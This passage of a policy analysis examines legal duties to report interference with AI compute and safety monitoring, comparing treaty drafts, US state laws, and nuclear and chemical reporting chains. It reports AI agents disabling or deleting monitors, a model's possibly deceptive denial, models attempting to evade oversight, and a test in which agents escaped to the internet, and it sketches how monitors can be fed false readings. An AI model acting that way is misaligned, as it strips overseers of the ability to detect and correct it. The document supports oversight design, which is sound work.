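| Whether the duty-holder may be the culprit | Yes, but a separate authority receives the report | Yes, and the same government controls the reporting channel |
| Search and inspection | By warrant or under a licence | Only as far as the state has agreed |
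| Gain from reporting | Avoids penalties and keeps its licence | Receives notices in return and lowers the risk of war |
| Whose acts count as its own | Employees doing their jobs and, in practice, its AI models | Officials, and private parties it instructs or controls |

### Punishment and inspection

A regulator can fine a company that fails to report, and a court can enforce the fine. No court has comparable general authority over states, although the European Union's court can fine member governments. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both governments accept its jurisdiction, and it can order compensation but not a fine. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach allows other parties to suspend the treaty. An injured state can also take countermeasures, which means withholding something it would otherwise owe. If one state stops reporting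 interference, the obvious countermeasure is for the other to stop too, but then both have less information.

If the owner of a data centre refuses to let a regulator in, the regulator can ask a judge for a warrant. A state normally has to admit foreign inspectors only if it has agreed to. The UN Security Council can impose inspections without that agreement, as it did on Iraq in 1991, but the United States and China can each veto such a decision.

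The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 comes closest to creating a power to search a state. Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another party's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. No state demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Even under this treaty, domestic law protects private owners. If an American company refuses to admit the inspectors, for example, US officials must get a warrant.

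### When the duty-holder is the culprit

American law doesn't let a company withhold a report on the ground that it would incriminate the company, although employees can refuse to incriminate themselves. The company's report normally goes to an official who had no part in the interference and can start an investigation. If a government ordered the tampering, the officials who should notify other countries work for the people who gave the order.

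International law can hold a state responsible for staying silent about a danger, even if nobody can prove who created it. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice couldn't establish who had laid the mines, but it ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about them, because it watched the channel closely, and that it was liable for failing to warn the ships. A foreign verifier could be in a similar position to Britain, able to show that a government must have known a monitor had been disabled but not who disabled it.

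The precedent has limits. The court relied partly on the danger to human life and on freedom of navigation, so an AI treaty would have to create its own duty to warn about a broken seal. Albania also didn't agree to pay until 1992.

### What each gains by reporting

A company reports mainly to avoid a penalty or the loss of a licence. It gains little from its competitors' reports, which it probably won't see. A state, by contrast, hears about interference on the other side in return for reporting its own. Reporting also makes the other side less likely to mistake an accident for a secret project.

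Reciprocity works best between countries that have similar amounts to report. The United States and China both have large data centres, so each could punish the other for not reporting by withholding its own notices. A country with one data hall has much less to withhold and would need another reason to comply, such as access to chips.

### Whose acts count

The UN's International Law Commission finished the main text on state responsibility, a set of articles, in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for what its officials do, even when they exceed their orders, and for what private parties do on its instructions or under its direction or control. International courts have read "control" narrowly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it didn't attribute the rebels' own violations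 to the United States. By that standard, a government isn't automatically responsible when an AI company it funds or owns breaks a seal, but it would be responsible if a ministry ordered the company to break it.

A treaty can avoid this problem by making the state responsible for what happens on its territory, whoever does it. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for nuclear safeguards agreements, covers material in all peaceful nuclear activities within a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. A state must therefore report a loss at a private plant even if the government was not involved.

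Companies are held responsible for their employees' actions more readily than states are for companies' actions. Under American federal law, an employee's crime counts as the company's own if the employee committed it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A technician who breaks a seal to steal chips for himself is not acting for the company, but the company would still have to report the broken seal if the duty applies to whoever discovers it.

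An AI model isn't a legal person, so it can't have a duty to report. The law has begun to hold companies responsible for what the AI models they use do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Since January 2026, California has barred companies sued over harm from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously. But these rules concern compensation, and they don't settle whether a company counts as knowing what its model did before any employee finds out. If an agent disables a monitor on Monday and an engineer finds out on Thursday, the company can plausibly argue that its reporting deadline runs from Thursday.

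### From the operator to the international agency

Nuclear safeguards already connect the two duties. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguards on Nuclear Material*, a company that runs an American plant under international safeguards must immediately telephone the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about a loss of material or a change in containment. A state must make a special report about the same events. The NRC then passes the company's information to the IAEA. The company can ask the NRC not to send especially sensitive details, but if the NRC agrees, it must keep them somewhere the IAEA can examine them.

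A broken seal can trigger that telephone call. The regulations define containment as containers, devices or structures that prevent undetected access to nuclear material, and the Federal Register's *Modified Small Quantities Protocol* (2018) gives a seal as an example. A camera counts as surveillance, so the duty to report doesn't cover a failed camera unless a licence condition adds it. The IAEA's model text has the same gap. An AI treaty that borrowed only the word "containment" would probably cover a broken seal on a server rack but not an unplugged usage monitor.

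American law enforces a plant operator's duty to call the NRC much more strictly than the NRC's task of informing the IAEA. An operator who wilfully fails to call can face criminal charges, and the NRC can also seek civil penalties or a court order. The regulations attach no criminal penalty to the NRC's task.

The NRC also controls the agency's access to the plant. The Code of Federal Regulations requires an NRC employee to accompany the agency's inspectors at all times, and the plant must turn away anyone whose credentials the NRC hasn't confirmed. This protects the plant from impostors but makes the inspectors depend on the government they are checking.

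The United States has nuclear weapons, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige it to accept safeguards. It accepted them voluntarily and excluded every site of direct national security significance. The same exclusion in an AI treaty would exempt military and intelligence data centres, which are probably the ones other governments would most want to check.

In the European Union, plant operators report to the European Commission instead. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) requires a special report as soon as an operator becomes aware of a loss or a change in containment, or of anything that leads it to think one has occurred. The operator sends what it knows and adds the cause later. The Commission "may" pass the information to the IAEA, but it must also apply the regulation in line with the EU's safeguards agreements, so it is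 less free to withhold a report than "may" suggests.

The European arrangement is harder for a guilty government to block. If a government secretly had a seal removed and the plant reported it, the report would go to an institution the government doesn't control. France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, has kept its defence installations outside the system.

The European Commission also requires a plant's local management to carry out the duties if a company outside the EU controls the plant. That rule would suit AI data centres well, because many in Europe belong to American companies, and a manager in Dublin shouldn't have to wait for headquarters in Seattle to approve a report.

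Operators have less time than states to file routine reports. A state has 30 days from the end of the month and European operators normally have 15, while an American plant must report a shipment of safeguarded material by the end of the next working day. The operators' earlier deadlines give the authorities time to check the figures before passing them on.

### Chemical declarations

Chemical weapons control has a similar reporting chain. An American factory that makes more than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year must declare its production to BIS, which also controls chip exports. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and can be turned into mustard gas. BIS prepares the national declaration, and the State Department sends it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The factory's figures for the previous year are due by 28 February, and the government's are due about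 a month later, 90 days after the end of the year.

The United States had to declare its chemical industry's activities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but this reporting didn't work at first because no domestic rules made companies supply the information. The convention came into force for the United States in April 1997, and the first declarations were due 30 days later. Congress didn't pass the necessary law until October 1998, and the Commerce Department didn't issue its regulations until the end of 1999, more than two years after the first declarations were due.

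Companies file these declarations on a schedule, so they are weaker evidence about urgent reports than the nuclear rules. But they show that an American office already collects sensitive information from private companies for an international inspectorate. A compute provider could similarly report interference with compute monitoring to BIS, which would pass the report to an international AI agency.

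Safety monitoring would be harder to include in a treaty. The three state laws send developers' reports to state officials, who can't sign a treaty and don't have to share the reports with the federal government. If California officials didn't share a report that a model had deceived its developer, the federal government would have nothing to pass on. A federal law that sent reports to the Commerce Department would solve this.

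### What the draft agreements require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a possible treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

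The draft would require governments to register their chips, update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and report monitored training runs before they start. A government that discovered a run above the limits would have to report it and stop it, whoever was responsible and however the government found out. Article IX includes a version of the nuclear chain, in which a researcher who accidentally discovered something in a restricted field could report it to a domestic agency, which would share the report with the Technical Body.

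Articles II to XII, which cover limits, monitoring and enforcement, contain no such duty for tampering. Suppose a company disables the cameras in its data hall to hide a forbidden training run. Chinese officials who discover the run have to report it, but if they find only the disabled cameras, the draft doesn't expressly require them to tell anyone. The draft's ban on interfering with national technical means applies to remote sensors, so it doesn't clearly cover cameras inside the hall.

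Other provisions partly make up for the gap. Inspectors who are in the building may notice a problem with the cameras themselves. If a government raises a concern, the other side has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, but this helps only if the first government already suspects something. An employee who reports evasion of verification would be protected from retaliation and could claim asylum abroad, but the draft doesn't require anyone to report it.

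The consequences of reporting could also discourage it. If the Technical Body decides it can't verify what the chips are doing, they must be switched off until it can. A data centre's operator therefore has a reason to keep the cameras working, but also to hide a failure that lasted only an hour. The draft assumes that unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, and it allows sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. A government that promptly reported an innocent failure might avoid that suspicion. A government that found signs of a real violation by a domestic company would have to decide whether the other side would believe the government wasn't involved.

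Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Every member of the Executive Council would have to agree to an inspection, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centre. If the Council agreed, the country would have 24 hours to open the site. The convention's rule seems better suited to suspected tampering, because a suspected country can't stop the inspection alone.

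The gap would be easy to fill because the draft already lets the Technical Body choose and update the verification methods, subject to a veto by either leading country, and many of the details belong in annexes that don't exist yet. A clause could require each government to report any unexplained failure or opening of a monitoring device, and to make operators report it first.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses more on how to detect tampering. Scher and Thiergart describe attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. An inspector could then count dead chips as evidence of interference. They also think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, and suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. These mechanisms would produce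 evidence or prevent some violations, but none would itself oblige a government to pass the evidence on. If a model refused someone's request to disable a monitor, perhaps nobody else would know about the request.

### The Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a more immediate proposal on 30 November 2026. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would have four parts: human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Under the part on openness, developers would tell governments and the public about risks and be "quick to report incidents".

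None of the four parts is a duty for one government to notify another. "Incidents" could include interference with monitoring, but the outline doesn't define the word or specify how many hours or days "quick" means. The part on human control would require people to be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and to step in. They can't do that if someone has disabled the monitoring, so there is a good case for counting interference as an incident.

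Negotiators have about a year before the Manchester summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27–28 November 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before then, in time for the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

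The United States may not sign a G20 agreement. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a September post in which President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The G20 also has no inspectors or court, and its members usually make political commitments that each carries out through its own laws. A shared definition of an incident and a shared deadline for companies would still be valuable, because differences between domestic deadlines can make a promise between states nearly useless.

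### A broken seal

Suppose the United States and China have signed a treaty with the limits in Scher and colleagues' draft, plus a duty to notify each other "immediately" of interference. A company in Ohio has 1,000 H100 chips that it may use only to run existing models. Slow network connections keep the chips from training a large model together, and a seal on the network rack shows whether anyone has opened it. On day 0 somebody breaks the seal and installs faster connections, and a technician notices on day 2.

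At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for H100s, the 1,000 chips could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations for training a new model in just under 12 days. The table assumes that training starts on day 0 and that the operator waits until its domestic deadline.

| Domestic rule | When the US government hears | Training possible by then, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate telephone call | Day 2 | 17% |
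| 72 hours from discovery | Day 5 | 43% |
| 15 days from discovery | Day 17 | 146% |

Under the 72-hour rule, which New York and Illinois will apply to developers, China can learn of the broken seal on day 5, while the run is less than half finished. Under California's 15-day rule, China may not learn of it until day 17, about five days after the chips could have passed the limit. In both cases, the US government notifies China as soon as it knows, so it can truthfully say that it acted immediately.

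China can't easily tell a slow company from a dishonest government. Suppose a Chinese inspector sees the broken seal on day 3 and China asks the US government for an explanation. Under the draft's five-day deadline, the US government must answer by day 8. With a 15-day domestic rule, that is nine days before the company has to tell it anything, so the US government would need the power to demand an answer from the company at once.

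The treaty's deadline could instead run from when the operator notices the seal. If governments then had 24 hours to notify each other, a country that gives companies 15 days to report would be in breach unless it changed that rule or its companies happened to report early. The simplest change would be to require an immediate telephone call, as the American nuclear rule does. Countries would also have to pass the domestic law before the treaty came into force, which the United States failed to do for chemical weapons.

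Even an immediate call would sometimes be too late. The draft sets a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model, and the 1,000 chips could reach it in about 28 hours. The technician doesn't notice the seal until day 2, so only an automatic alarm on the rack could alert China in time.

If the US government ordered the tampering, it has known since day 0 and breaches the treaty from the start by not reporting it. The technician still notices on day 2, and the company still reports by day 5, as the law requires, but the report goes to the government that gave the order. That government learns only who has noticed. Officials can then classify the matter and forbid anyone to discuss it. A shorter domestic deadline would only make this happen sooner.

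China would have to learn of the tampering some other way. Its inspectors might find the broken seal, unless the site was one of the sensitive facilities where the draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access. The United States could block a challenge inspection in the Executive Council. The technician could report the tampering to the Technical Body herself, and the draft would forbid the US government from dismissing or prosecuting her for it. But the government that ordered the tampering would also be responsible for enforcing that ban, so the offer of asylum in another country would probably be worth more to her.

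## When a sign of interference should trigger a report

A broken seal is easy to recognise, but most signs of interference are ambiguous, such as a chip that stops answering location checks, a two-hour gap in a log, or an agent's wrong account of what it did. If the law requires a report only once someone has explained the sign, the report may come too late to be useful. But if it requires a report of every unexplained sign, officials will mostly receive reports of ordinary faults, such as faulty cables.

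### Five possible triggers

A law can require a report only after interference has contributed to death, injury or serious damage. Most of the reportable incidents defined in the American state laws require harm of this sort, as do those in the EU's AI Act. Companies can easily apply this trigger and will seldom file needless reports. But disabling a monitor doesn't hurt anyone by itself, and any harm may come months later. Arnold and Llerena point out that by then a report adds little to what the government and the public already know.

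The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in 16 sectors, such as energy and health care, to report serious incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), an incident counts only if it "actually jeopardizes" an information system or the information on it, so nobody has to be hurt. It must also be "substantial", for instance by seriously disrupting operations. An intruder who erased a developer's monitoring records would probably meet the first condition but might not meet the second.

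If the trigger is **proven interference**, a report is due once someone establishes that a person or model deliberately interfered. Nearly every report would describe real interference. However, the company usually runs the inquiry, and can delay or avoid reporting by running it slowly or never finishing it.

An attempt to interfere with oversight or monitoring is worth reporting even if it fails, because the next one may succeed. But reporting every attempt would be difficult, because any company on the internet faces automated break-in attempts all day, and developers' own agents keep trying small ways around safeguards. Under Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer would have to report an attempted theft of model weights only if it reasonably judged that the thief had a "credible prospect" of getting them. The bill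 sets no such limit for a model's attempts to evade oversight. Adding one would reduce the number of reports, but the developers that most overrated their own defences would report the least.

A duty to report could apply when a monitor stops sending data or cannot confirm what it is meant to check. A technician or a computer can apply this trigger without working out who did what. But ordinary faults also set it off, and it misses interference that feeds the monitor false data. For example, a smuggler who has extracted a chip's secret key can keep its location checks looking normal for years.

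Huizenga's June 2026 text, which would let the Commerce Department adopt this trigger for exported chips, gives exporters a reasonable time to verify or repair the tracking before they must report. That would prevent many false alarms, but it could hide real gaps in tracking. Suppose some chips in Kuala Lumpur stop responding for three weeks, and the exporter then gets them working again in the right building. The exporter could argue that it has nothing to report because the tracking now confirms their location, although nobody knows where the chips were during those weeks. Commerce could prevent this by requiring exporters to report any gap longer than a fixed time, even if the gap has ended.

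In a near miss, only luck prevents interference or its consequences. Suppose an engineer writes a script to switch off the logging on a training run, and the run crashes for an unrelated reason before the script starts. A regulator may learn more from this than from an attempt that a safeguard blocked, because the crash reveals that there may have been no working safeguard. But somebody has to judge what would otherwise have happened. Under Moran's bill, a near miss counts only if the developer's safeguards played no part in preventing the harm, and a company can nearly always name a safeguard that helped a little. Near misses therefore seem better suited to a periodic summary than to a 72-hour deadline.

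| Trigger | What the duty-holder must establish | What it tends to miss | Likely needless reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Interference contributed to injury or damage | Disabled monitors where harm comes later or never | Few |
| Proven interference | Somebody acted deliberately | Cases where the inquiry stalls | Few |
| Attempt | Somebody tried | Attempts that leave no trace | Routine probing that safeguards block |
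| Silent monitor | The monitor stopped or couldn't confirm | Monitors that give false normal readings | Power cuts and network faults |
| Near miss | What would have happened without luck | Lucky escapes that nobody noticed | Speculation about what might have happened |

For compute monitoring, the main trigger should probably be a monitor that stops reporting, with a separate duty to report credible evidence of tampering even when the readings look normal. The second duty would cover the smuggler with the extracted key if an employee sent the exporter photographs of the tampering.

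### How strong the evidence must be

Existing and proposed rules use at least four standards of evidence. The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires notice when there are "signs" of interference. Huizenga's original bill of May 2025 required notice when there was "credible information" of tampering. The standard in New York and Illinois is reasonable belief, and Moran's bill requires either knowledge or reasonable belief.

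In an invented case that shows how much the choice of trigger matters, one of a developer's monitors stops at 09:00 on 4 May. At 15:00, a contractor sends in a screenshot that appears to show an agent deleting the monitor. By noon on 5 May, engineers have matched the screenshot to the logs and ruled out a planned update. An internal inquiry confirms the finding at noon on 18 May.

| Standard | What satisfies it | Clock starts | 72-hour deadline |
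|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | The monitor stops | 4 May, 09:00 | 7 May, 09:00 |
| Credible information | The contractor's screenshot | 4 May, 15:00 | 7 May, 15:00 |
| Reasonable belief | Logs match and no update explains the deletion | 5 May, 12:00 | 8 May, 12:00 |
| Knowledge | The inquiry's conclusion | 18 May, 12:00 | 21 May, 12:00 |

In this case, requiring knowledge instead of a reasonable belief delays the report by 13 days. Accepting signs alone would bring the report only 27 hours earlier than requiring a reasonable belief, and would cause many more false alarms.

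New York nearly chose the slowest standard, under which the 72 hours run only from a determination that an incident has occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes that standard from the memo Governor Hochul issued when she signed the original act. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), adds a second starting point, when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". It joins the two with "or", without expressly providing that the earlier one governs. A company could argue that it may wait for the later one, but a court would probably disagree, because that reading would make the addition pointless.

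The wording of "reasonable belief" also affects when the reporting period starts. In New York, and in Illinois according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the period starts when the developer has learned enough facts to justify the belief. Under Moran's bill, it starts when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. A company whose engineers had all the facts but whose managers carefully avoided drawing a conclusion might argue under Moran's bill that it never believed anything reportable had happened, a defence that is much weaker in New York and Illinois.

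A company still needs some time to look into an alarm. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* explains that the reasonable-belief standard in CISA's 2024 proposed rule permits a brief preliminary assessment by experts. CISA wrote in the proposal that the assessment should take hours, not days.

Companies sometimes report early even when the deadline starts only once they have made a determination. Since December 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. Several disclosed incidents before deciding whether they were material, or after deciding that they weren't. In May 2024, an official of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked companies to put such disclosures under a different heading, so that investors could tell them apart. But a company that stays silent about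 a breach risks a lawsuit from its shareholders. That gives it a reason to disclose early, which may not apply to a confidential report to a regulator.

Legislators have to choose the event that triggers a report and the required standard of certainty together. A company can know within a minute that a monitor has stopped, but may never know whether anyone interfered with it. A rule that required a report only when a company was certain that a monitor had stopped would therefore often produce earlier reports than one that required a report when the company reasonably believed someone had interfered.

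### False alarms among 100,000 chips

Suppose an exporter has sold 100,000 chips abroad and checks each one's location every day. The numbers in this example are invented. Somebody has tampered with 5 of the chips, and those 5 fail every check. The other 99,995 are where they should be, but network trouble and software faults make about 100 of them (0.1%) fail each day. If the exporter reports every failure, it sends BIS about 105 reports a day, and fewer than 5% of them concern real tampering.

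Suppose the exporter runs a second check before reporting. It tries again from another server, and if that fails, it asks the data centre for a photograph of the chip's serial number. If this clears 98% of the honest failures, about 2 remain. BIS then gets about 7 reports, 5 of them real.

The general formula is:

share of reports that are real = T ÷ (T + H × f × (1 − c))

T is the number of tampered chips that fail, H is the number of honest chips, f is the share of honest chips that fail, and c is the share of those failures that the second check clears. With no second check, c is 0 and the answer is 5 ÷ 105, or 4.8%. With the second check, the answer is 5 ÷ 7, or 71%.

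Both systems look better over one day than over a month, because the 5 tampered chips stay the same while most of the chips that fail without tampering are new each day. After 30 days, the exporter without a second check will have sent about 3,000 false reports and identified only those 5 tampered chips. With the second check, it will have sent about 60 false reports.

If the second check takes three days, whoever took the chips has three more days to use or hide them. That delay hardly matters for 5 chips, but it would for 5,000. When thousands of chips in one building fail together, the exporter should report the failure at once, even though the most likely cause is a cut cable. One call to the building may settle the matter, and the loss would be serious if the cause was something else.

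The second check can also make mistakes. If a forged photograph gets one tampered chip past it, BIS receives 6 reports, of which 4 are real. That share is still 67%, so a regulator looking only at it would barely notice the missed chip.

Whether 105 reports a day are too many depends mainly on the form they take. A computer can sort 105 lines of data instantly, but 105 letters from lawyers would keep an office busy. CISA faces this problem on a larger scale. It estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). If each filed one needless report a year, CISA would receive more than 860 a day. Companies and other commenters warned that the proposal's broad definition would flood the agency with low-impact reports, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber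 Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

Experience with European data protection law suggests that over-reporting is a real but manageable problem. Since May 2018, companies have had to report most breaches of personal data within 72 hours. That September, the British regulator said that it was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and that about a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to its staff, that they didn't have to report anything.

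### When the suspect is an AI model

Somebody can eventually open the server rack to check a chip, but a second check of a model may not settle anything. Two careful engineers could read the logs of the October monitor removal at OpenAI and disagree about whether the agent's denial was a lie or a mistake. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is also no agreed way to evaluate loss of control. It compares the problem with the term "critical safety incident" to the one with CIRCIA, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

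If the trigger depends on deception or intent, many cases will be disputed, and the company can decide them in its own favour. A better trigger would be that a model removed, disabled, altered or bypassed a monitor without authorisation. Logs can usually show whether that happened. This trigger would cover both of the October agents at OpenAI, and the company could address what they intended in a later report.

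Arnold and Llerena think deception or loss of control should be enough to require a report but shouldn't be necessary. They think the duty should depend on whether the information would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Unexpected behaviour and failures of safety or security measures would both qualify. This test fits the purpose of reporting better than a list of acts does. But what counts as unexpected depends on what the company expected, so a company that expected the worst of its models could report very little. A list of acts is cruder but easier to enforce, and a regulator could revise it as particular events became familiar, which Arnold and Llerena also favour.

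Such a list still needs a seriousness threshold, or developers will have to report every agent that stops a monitor for 20 seconds during a badly handled software update. The nuclear rule about a hole in a uranium store suggests asking whether the model could have done something dangerous while nobody was watching. If an agent was editing a spreadsheet during those 20 seconds, the event can wait for a quarterly summary. If a monitor was off for six hours while an agent had access to the company's model weights, the developer should tell the regulator at once.

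### Exempting tests

Developers deliberately try to provoke their models into deceiving people and attacking safeguards, to test whether they will. Without an exemption for behavior provoked in these tests, the most diligent developers would file the most reports, and some would respond by testing less. But an exemption that is too broad could let a company avoid reporting almost anything.

The state laws and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, exempt an evaluation "designed to elicit" the behaviour. This exemption could be too wide, because the developer says what its tests are for and could describe months of ordinary internal use as one long evaluation. If a model escapes during an exempt test, the exemption might also be read to cover what the model then does to somebody else's computers, even though a test of escape isn't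 designed to elicit an attack on a bystander.

Moran's exemption could be too narrow because it doesn't cover behaviour that indicates what the model would do in deployment, which is what a good test is meant to reveal. A developer that catches its model sabotaging a monitor in a realistic test would have to report it within seven days, while one that gets the same result in an obviously artificial test would not have to report it. The bill would give developers a reason to build worse tests. The government should receive results from realistic tests, but results from a closed test environment are rarely urgent, so a quarterly summary would usually be soon enough.

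One solution is to make developers record each test before it starts. The record could be a few lines with a reliable time stamp, stating which systems the model may touch, which monitors it may attack, and when the test ends. Anything the model did within those limits would be exempt from urgent reporting. If it went beyond them, the ordinary trigger would apply. Researchers running exploratory tests can't predict what a model will do, but they can nearly always say where it is supposed to do it. Under this rule, the breach of Hugging Face would have fallen outside the exemption as soon as the agents reached the internet, whatever the purpose of the test.

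Congress may still rewrite the federal exemption. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The revised version would generally let states keep enforcing laws that protect people at least as well as the federal one, so developers might have to apply different state and federal exemptions to the same test.

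### A short notice first, a full report later

A company knows least about an incident at the start, when a warning is most useful. Two-stage reporting therefore requires a few facts quickly and an explanation later. The EU's NIS2 directive requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. American banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. The rule prescribes no form for the notice, so a phone call is enough.

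Two-stage reporting also makes the tradeoff between delay and false alarms less severe. The chip exporter could immediately send a one-line notice for each of the 105 failures, then run its second check and cancel the 98 notices found to be innocent. BIS would lose no time on the 5 tampered chips. But its staff would have to get used to ignoring most individual notices for a few days, and they might come to ignore the important ones too.

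Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and a thorough report later when rapid reporting would hinder fixing the problem. They think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, may not need rapid reporting. The case for speed is stronger for interference with monitoring, because evidence disappears. A technician who plugs a device back in may destroy the only trace of how somebody disabled it. The first notice should therefore trigger a duty to preserve records. CISA's proposed rule would require companies to keep data about an incident for two years, according to JD Supra.

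The second stage also has to be compulsory, as it would be under Moran's bill. Otherwise a developer can send a short statement and stop there, as the state laws allow. Moran's bill also directs the Secretary of Commerce to design the system for cases where the facts are still incomplete.

There is little evidence yet on how well CIRCIA's version of this will work. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed a September 2026 target for the final version, and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October. It was still under review on 10 November, when Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA had added details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to its existing form. Such details help analysts compare attacks, but they belong in the second report, because a company that has to classify an attacker's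 methods first will send its warning later.

Duplicate reports are another avoidable burden. New York's office may accept a report made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule if the developer sends the office a copy at the same time. California has a similar provision. If Congress or a federal agency creates a suitable rule, one notice could serve several authorities.

### Periodic summaries

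Each blocked attempt, short outage or test result is minor, but a regulator can learn a good deal from the totals. In the invented chip case, a 90-day quarter would produce about 9,000 honest failures, of which the second check would clear 8,820. If another exporter with similar chips reported that it had cleared every failure, BIS would have a good reason to ask how.

Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports partly because they cost less and don't push companies to rush an assessment before a product launch. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports, so that no company suffers for searching thoroughly. That would work for blocked attempts but not for an unexplained gap in a particular data hall, because an inspector needs to know which hall to visit.

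New York's quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk, like California's, cover only assessments that the developer has made, so a developer that made none that quarter would have nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum requirements for assessments, such a rule encourages companies to skip them or do them badly. A fixed table would avoid this problem. It would list hours of monitoring lost, alarms raised, alarms cleared and attempts blocked, with zeros where there were none.

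Officials would have to interpret trends in reported attempts carefully. If a developer reports 400 attempts by its models to get around monitoring in one quarter and 40 in the next, the models may be trying less often, or they may have become better at hiding their attempts.

### Interference that nobody detects

A duty to report covers only what somebody detects. If a company's monitoring catches 20 of 100 acts of interference and the company reports all 20, it has obeyed the law, but the regulator still doesn't know about the other 80. This is a practical concern, since outside testers found gaps in a leading developer's internal monitoring in 2026. A very low trigger for reporting could make detection worse, because a company that has to report every alarm can reduce its work by making its alarms less sensitive.

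Regulators could estimate the detection rate by running secret drills. For example, BIS might silence 10 of its own monitoring devices at random sites and count how many reports arrived, and how soon. If only 6 arrived, it could suspect that it was also missing a large share of real failures, though 10 drills would give only a rough estimate. In a similar test in 2015, undercover American investigators reportedly got mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Drills would reveal much less about a model that deceives its monitor, because testers can only imitate deceptions they have thought of.

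## Whether reporting should be compulsory

Firms could report interference voluntarily, and some already publish accounts of it. The case for compelling them runs as follows:

1. Interference with monitoring reveals danger before anyone is harmed.
2. Often only the firm knows about the interference.
3. Firms won't volunteer enough of what they know.
4. Whoever receives the reports can act on them.
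5. The benefits of a duty exceed its costs.
6. Therefore the law should require firms to report.

The argument needs all five premises. For example, a duty to report is pointless if the recipient can't act on reports, however much firms are hiding.

### Supporters and opponents

The legal researchers Arnold and Llerena argue for compulsory reporting because AI companies know more about the technology than governments do. They add that evidence from real incidents could settle some political disagreements, since people who disagree about AI often disagree about facts. Representatives Moran, Obernolte and Trahan have included a duty to report in their bills. According to Lau and colleagues, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also called for mandatory AI incident reporting in November 2026.

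In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, but it didn't endorse the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The duty to report incidents is among the provisions it did not endorse.

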